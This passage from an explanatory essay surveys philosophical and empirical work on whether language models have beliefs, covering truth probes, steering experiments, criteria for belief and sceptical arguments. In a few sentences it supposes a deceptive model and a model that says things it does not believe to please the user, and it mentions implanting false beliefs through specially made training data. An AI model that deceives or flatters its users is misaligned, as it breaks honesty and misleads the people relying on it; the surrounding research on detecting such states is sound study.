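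- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could represent the property incorrectly.

The reversed stock tips carry information about prices, but they fail the use condition as an account of the uncle's beliefs because he doesn't act on them.

It is fairly easy to test whether a model uses a representation of grammatical number. After "People", a model will probably predict "are". If a researcher changes the part of the activation that represents number from plural to singular, the model should predict "is". Testing whether a model uses a representation of truth is harder because the expected effect depends on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but their outputs would differ.

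Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation should be a separate condition. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant, since a model that represents claims as true or false could represent a false claim as true, or a true one as false.

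Misrepresentation still matters in practice, because researchers can tell whether a probe tracks the model's beliefs or the facts only when the model believes something false, such as a claim they have tried to implant.

### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

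*Accuracy* requires the readings to be mostly correct on statements the model should have true beliefs about. Azaria and Mitchell's probe did fairly well on this criterion, even on topics left out of its training. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the criterion to the way we might interpret a speaker of an unknown language. We would start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and leave less obvious subjects, such as monetary policy, for later.

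They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, because a researcher who controls a model's training data could trick it into believing falsehoods. They decided that reasonableness was usually too hard to test, but that this requirement might suit models trained on specially made data, such as Slocum and colleagues' models.

*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent and the same method to work on logical combinations of sentences. Bürger and colleagues' classifier works well on negated sentences but much less well on sentences joined by "and" or "or". Its accuracy is only an indirect test of coherence, since a classifier could be right about a conjunction and wrong about one of its parts.

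*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading the representation work across subjects. A truth direction that reversed between statements about cities and statements about numbers would fail. Azizian and colleagues' probes did poorly on this criterion because even those trained on several tasks lost much of their accuracy on a new one.

Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for convenience. A model that tracked truth in a piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not easily read its belief about a new subject. Uniformity does not require one direction at one layer. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complex sentences worked better at later layers, and a method could allow for this and still be uniform.

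*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Marks and Tegmark made a model treat false sentences as true, which is evidence of use. But a direction for likely wording had nearly as large an effect as their truth direction, so the result isn't clearly specific to truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein sketch a more demanding test in which a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher shifts the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation affects its practical advice as well as its judgments about whether sentences are true. Ying and colleagues' steering experiment measured effects on factual answers. Most domain-specific directions improved the answers slightly, while the general direction made them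 slightly worse.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria together. They trained linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads.

| Criterion | Finding |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models were strongly sensitive to truth |
| Use | Moving activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
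| Uniformity | Training on diverse data gave consistent directions across domains |

The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, language models can have attitudes such as belief. One such account is minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

Of the four criteria, coherence has the weakest result, and the basic tests mostly examine coherence. A representation could track truth and influence a model's output yet give a sentence and its negation inconsistent scores. On Herrmann and Levinstein's graded view, such a representation would still be belief-like to some extent. The uniformity result is ambiguous in the same way as Ying and colleagues' broad probe, because a probe trained on diverse data may have found one general representation or combined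 several narrow ones.

### Looking inside the model or at what it does

How much a failure matters also depends on what a belief is. In *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder notes that some people find it almost obvious that models have beliefs, while others think the idea may be a category error. Much of the philosophical debate is between representationalists and interpretationists.

*Representationalists*, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on the rest of the system. Researchers who share this view have reason to use probes. Herrmann and Levinstein also have a practical argument for looking inside, which is that the usual ways of eliciting honest answers from people don't work on language models. For example, an economist might pay people for their forecasts using the *Brier score*. Someone who reports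 a probability of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If the person's real degree of belief is p, the expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)².

The expected payment is largest when the reported probability x equals the believed probability p, so honesty pays best. But a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can read and edit a model's activations and restart it from the same state, which they can't do with a person.

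Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models have internal representations of the world. For instance, one Othello model's training left out a quarter of the possible games, yet the model played those games as well as the rest, so it had not simply memorised moves. They think it is still uncertain whether such representations guide behaviour stably enough to count as beliefs.

*Interpretationists*, such as Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if the best explanation of its behaviour includes them. They take its goals to be what its actions tend to bring about, and its beliefs to be what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. On this view, contradictory answers are evidence against belief, but a failed probe is not. Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting decisions across many prompts is the kind of evidence interpretationists look for.

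Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. If a small change in wording produces very different behaviour, stable beliefs and goals can't easily explain it. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, so conflicting answers would be like a disagreement between two people. This reply could be used to excuse almost any inconsistency between conversations, including opposite verdicts on the same sentence. Anyone who accepts this reply would also need to explain why the best models gave such similar probabilities in Potash's separate conversations, perhaps by saying that the agents inherit most of their beliefs from the same training.

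Another possibility they raise is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. This fits cases where a model adopts the user's opinion, but it doesn't explain why stray punctuation would change an answer, since the user presumably wants the same thing either way.

Models that work as agents give us richer behaviour to interpret. A coding agent can plan a task, write and test a program, and revise the plan when a test fails. We naturally explain this by what the agent believes about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this is striking evidence, but they point out that users set the goals and that current agents usually begin each session without memories of earlier ones.

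### Belief, acceptance and context

Friedman and Duede argue that probes cannot distinguish belief from *acceptance*. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they define accepting a claim as treating it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, a defence lawyer might accept that a client is innocent while preparing the case. Acceptance can meet many of the criteria for belief because it guides behaviour, occurs in many domains and has to be fairly coherent.

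One way to distinguish belief from acceptance is by what changes them. Beliefs respond to evidence and otherwise stay much the same from one situation to another, while acceptance also depends on the practical stakes. A researcher therefore needs to vary both the evidence and the stakes, and see which changes whether the model treats a claim as true.

A model's beliefs may also be *fragmented*, so that different contexts bring out different beliefs. The model trained on the false law of gravity could be an example, and a probe applied only while the model solved problems could miss beliefs that appear in other contexts.

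Friedman and Duede recommend studying behaviour first, across conversations that vary the model's instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the amount of earlier text available to the model. They support this with an example from neuroscience. Biologists had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. The biologists then watched the fish hunt and learned that such signals come mainly from other fish, while signals from prey cover a much smaller area. When they tested these smaller-area signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

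A failed test is a good argument against relying on a single probe reading, but researchers can also apply the same probe in different contexts. Schouten and colleagues added premises that supported or contradicted a hypothesis. Their probes responded in the right direction, though random characters affected them too. Slocum and colleagues put models in situations where acting on a false claim would cause harm. Models that were only pretending to believe the claim used it less than models trained to believe it. Their experiment tested behaviour, and applying a fixed probe in the same situations could show whether the internal readings differ as well.

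Not every change in a reading counts against belief. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns E should change their degree of belief in A from P₀(A) to

P₁(A) = P₀(A | E),

the probability they previously gave to A on the assumption that E was true. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, but it can take account of new information in the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein use this point to answer an argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a believer must be able to change its beliefs in response to strong counter-evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time.

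### Scepticism about belief in language models

Some sceptics have an objection that doesn't depend on any particular test. In 2022, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued that a basic language model only predicts which words are likely to follow others, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia "knows" where Burundi is would be a figure of speech.

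Bender and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2021, calling language models "stochastic parrots" that combine words according to probability without reference to meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein note that supporters of this view often cite models that agree with contradictory claims in different conversations. This is close to inferring from a failed test that a model has no beliefs, and it has the same gap, since a model could give contradictory answers for many reasons.

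Levinstein and Herrmann reply that Shanahan confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to achieve it. An investor may care only about profit but still needs beliefs about which companies will do well. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text might represent what is true because that helps it predict. Herrmann and Levinstein add that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and we came to track the truth about some things as a by-product.

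The reply shows that a text predictor could have beliefs, but not that any existing model does. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that some environments put little pressure on a system to form accurate beliefs, and some even favour having no beliefs. Researchers therefore have to find out whether next-word prediction favours beliefs.

The experiments on negation give some evidence against the claim that a model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated sentences can separate true from false even when the false wording is more likely, so activations carry information about truth beyond how likely the words are. Shanahan could reply that an encyclopedia carries such information too. The more relevant evidence is that changing a model's activations along a truth direction can change its answer. This suggests that the model uses the information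 to produce its answers, which an encyclopedia doesn't do.

Levinstein and Herrmann concede that they have not fully answered another part of the sceptics' argument, the claim that a language model's predictions don't come from any model of the world. They suggest studying the language model's *latent variables*, which are quantities it infers to predict what it observes. For example, someone predicting coin tosses might estimate how biased the coin is. To show that a language model's latent variables amount to beliefs about the world, researchers would have to identify them experimentally and explain what makes them true or false.
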